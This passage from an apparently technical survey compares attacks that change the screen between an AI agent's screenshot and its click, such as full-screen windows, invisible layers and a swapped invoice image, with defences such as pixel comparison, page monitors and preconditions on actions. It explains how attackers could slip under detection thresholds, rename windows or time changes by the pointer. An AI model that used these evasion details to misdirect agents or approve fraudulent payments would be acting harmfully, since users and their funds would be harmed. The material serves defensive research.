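| A notification, dialog or full-screen window appears | 30 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| A hidden window rises over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| An invisible layer appears over a web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

All 30 successes in the top row came from the full-screen window. The corner notification was too far from the target to catch a click, and the dialog usually stopped the agent from continuing. The hidden window worked only if it was in the right place. When the attacker positioned it for Claude's clicks, it caught 58 percent of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. The invisible layer covered the whole page and worked in at least 91 percent of trials on each of the three models.

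The defence takes another screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures, and cancels the action if the score is below 0.92.
- It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the action if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels have changed by more than 20 levels of brightness out of 255.
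- It looks for new windows with words such as "security" or "warning" in their titles.

Together these take less than a tenth of a second. Harmless changes scored at least 0.97 in the first comparison. The raised window averaged 0.54 but scored as high as 0.89, close to the cut-off. An attacker can avoid the title check by renaming the window.

The study's main result is that the defence stopped all 180 attacks in the top two rows. Ninety of these were notifications and dialogs that had misdirected no clicks in trials without the defence. At the success rates in those trials, about 75 of the 180 attacks would have succeeded.

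The defence missed the invisible layer because the layer changes no pixels, so both screenshots look the same. Unrelated browser animation caused the one cancellation in 45 trials. The study proposes also checking the page's structure, but does not implement this check. Jiang and colleagues' monitors would probably record a newly added layer, though nobody has tested them on this attack. The monitors could not record the hidden window because they work only inside the page.

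### A picture that changes at the same address

The portal might show each invoice as an image that changes after the screenshot but keeps the same address, size and position. An animated image can do this by showing a different frame after a few seconds. A live stream, such as one from a webcam, can also deliver new pictures without changing the address in the page. Neither study tested this kind of change, so the likely results can only be inferred from the designs of the defences.

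The page monitors would probably record nothing, because the image element keeps the same address and size and the page's text has not changed. Clicking by element doesn't help either, because the "Approve" button is the correct one. The monitors should detect a script that gives the image a new address. They would probably also detect one that reassigns the old address to force a reload, since browsers normally record that as an attribute change.

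A screenshot comparison can detect the change if enough pixels differ. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2 percent threshold is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A 300 by 300 product photo has 90,000 pixels, so replacing it with a different photo would almost certainly cancel the click.

A changed account number is much harder to detect. If each digit occupies 10 by 16 pixels, eight digits cover 1,280 pixels, less than a third of the threshold. The more sensitive comparison covers only the area within 80 pixels of the click. An attacker could therefore change the whole account number without stopping the approval if the number is more than 80 pixels from the button.

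Other agent software checks windows and controls more than pictures. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that lets an agent act through code, through accessibility data (descriptions of the controls on a screen) or by clicking. The system checks the arrangement and order of the windows before clicking at coordinates, and checks a control's identity before acting on it. Neither check would detect a new picture inside the same window.

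Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes agent code that checks just before an action whether the live page still matches the last observation. Its error codes cover a frame that has changed at the click location and a target element that has disappeared. It also keeps the last observed page content and an element's geometry for comparison. These signals would probably miss the changed invoice too, unless the stored content includes the picture's pixels.

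*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most suitable design for this case. The software covers untrusted parts of a page with labelled blocks. When the agent needs information from a covered region, the software shows that region to a separate model and saves an image of it along with its accessibility data. Immediately before the agent acts, the software compares both with the live region and rejects the action if either has changed.

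| Design | What it compares | Would it detect the changed invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Elements, text, attributes and sizes | Probably not |
| *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* | Pixels near the click and across the screen; new window titles | Only if the change is large or near the click |
| Wang and colleagues | Window layout or the identity of the target | Probably not |
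| Choudhary and colleagues | The picture and accessibility data of each region the agent used | Probably |

Choudhary and colleagues evaluated the system on ordinary tasks without attacks, so they have no detection rate for changed pictures. The check also covers only the regions the agent asked about, so it does not compare the account number if the agent never read it.

### Harmless movement

Comparing only the regions the agent used also avoids many false alarms. For example, a blocked-out advertisement can change without stopping a payment, because the agent never relied on it.

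A comparison of the whole screen has no such exemption. A 1,200 by 300 pixel banner covers 17 percent of the screen. If it changed every five seconds, the desktop defence would cancel most actions, because the average action arrives 6.51 seconds after the screenshot. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and moving page elements can also trigger their monitors.

The desktop study reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but that is too few trials to rule out a true rate of nearly 10 percent per action. The browser animation that cancelled one of the 45 invisible-layer trials was in effect a false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of one in 45 actions, about 59 percent of forty-action tasks would have at least one.

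Software can avoid these alarms by ignoring movement, but then it misses attacks that look like movement. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that compares the page before and after each action to tell the model whether the action had any effect. It compares the address, title, number of elements, length of the text, scroll position and selected field, which Han chose partly because clocks and carousels don't affect them. The method isn't meant for security, and it would also miss a swapped picture.

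It also missed the change when one tooltip replaced another of the same length, so Han added a hash of the text for such cases. A false account number would usually have the same length as the real one.

A company that controls the agent's browser can remove some movement on the page by blocking advertisements and turning off animation. This makes a strict comparison more practical, but it doesn't help with prices and other data that the agent needs to see updated.

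### The gap after the final check

Even a perfect comparison happens slightly before the click. Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds. If planning takes ten seconds, validation shortens the attack window by a factor of about 77.

They also estimated an attacker's chance of hitting the gap. Suppose the model's planning time is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds. If w is shorter than that range, an attacker who schedules one change succeeds with a probability of at most

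w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 percent. In 1,000 real trials with the change fixed at 13 seconds, the attack succeeded twice. In another 1,000 with the change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds, it succeeded three times. The formula predicts about 26 successes for the fixed time, so it overestimates the risk, probably because real planning times vary more than it assumes.

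A failed attempt can expose the attacker, because any recorded change before the final check produces an alert. However, the trials covered only changes made at a scheduled time. A page's script can also react to the pointer moving over a button, and some agent software may move the pointer after the final check. The attacker could then use that movement to time the change, which would be much more reliable than guessing.

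To close the gap, the browser would have to check and act in one step, as a database does when it tests a condition and writes in a single statement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent send an action with a precondition, such as the target's identity and position, and that the browser act only if the precondition still holds. For the changed invoice, the precondition would also need to include a hash of the displayed picture. They also propose briefly freezing part of the page during the action.

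Some services already offer a similar protection for data. For example, a limit order to buy stock goes through only at or below a set price. The exchange checks the price as it makes the trade, so an outdated price on the agent's screen cannot cause a purchase above the limit.

### When the check fails

After an action is cancelled, the agent still has a task to finish. Jiang and colleagues alert the user. Wang and colleagues return a new screenshot so that the model can choose again. Choudhary and colleagues also take a new observation, and count the rejected attempt towards a limit on the number of turns. Without a limit, a page that never stops changing could keep the agent running indefinitely.

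Trying again can make matters worse if the page keeps moving. In Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, agents had to click a moving balloon or type a login code that changed. The researchers compared keeping the original action, running the model again, and updating only the click position or code just before acting. These are the successes out of 100 with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| What changed while the model was working | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the position or code |
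|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon jumped once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| The login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added a delay of up to 6.1 seconds, and by then the balloon had moved. An update took about a thousandth of a second. The updates were written for each task and worked because the agent's goal stayed the same. In another task, a trading signal reversed, and Chen and Wang concluded that the agent needed to make a new decision.

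Automatic updates are safe for an invoice agent only if the change cannot affect what the agent approves. The software can follow an "Approve" button that moves down the page, but automatically accepting a changed account number would carry out the attack. If the number changes, the software should instead take a new screenshot, run the injection detector on it and ask the model to decide again. For a payment, it should stop and show the clerk the old and new screenshots.

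Checking an action afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a second model could compare the action's result with what the agent intended. This could catch a click that opened the wrong advertisement, so the agent could go back. But the second model can make mistakes, each check adds another model call, and a bank may be unable to reverse a payment.

If the bank accepts payment orders directly from software, the company can use pinned retrieval to keep the live page out of the decision. The software sends the bank the account number and amount from the stored invoice, so a picture that later changes on the portal does not affect the payment.
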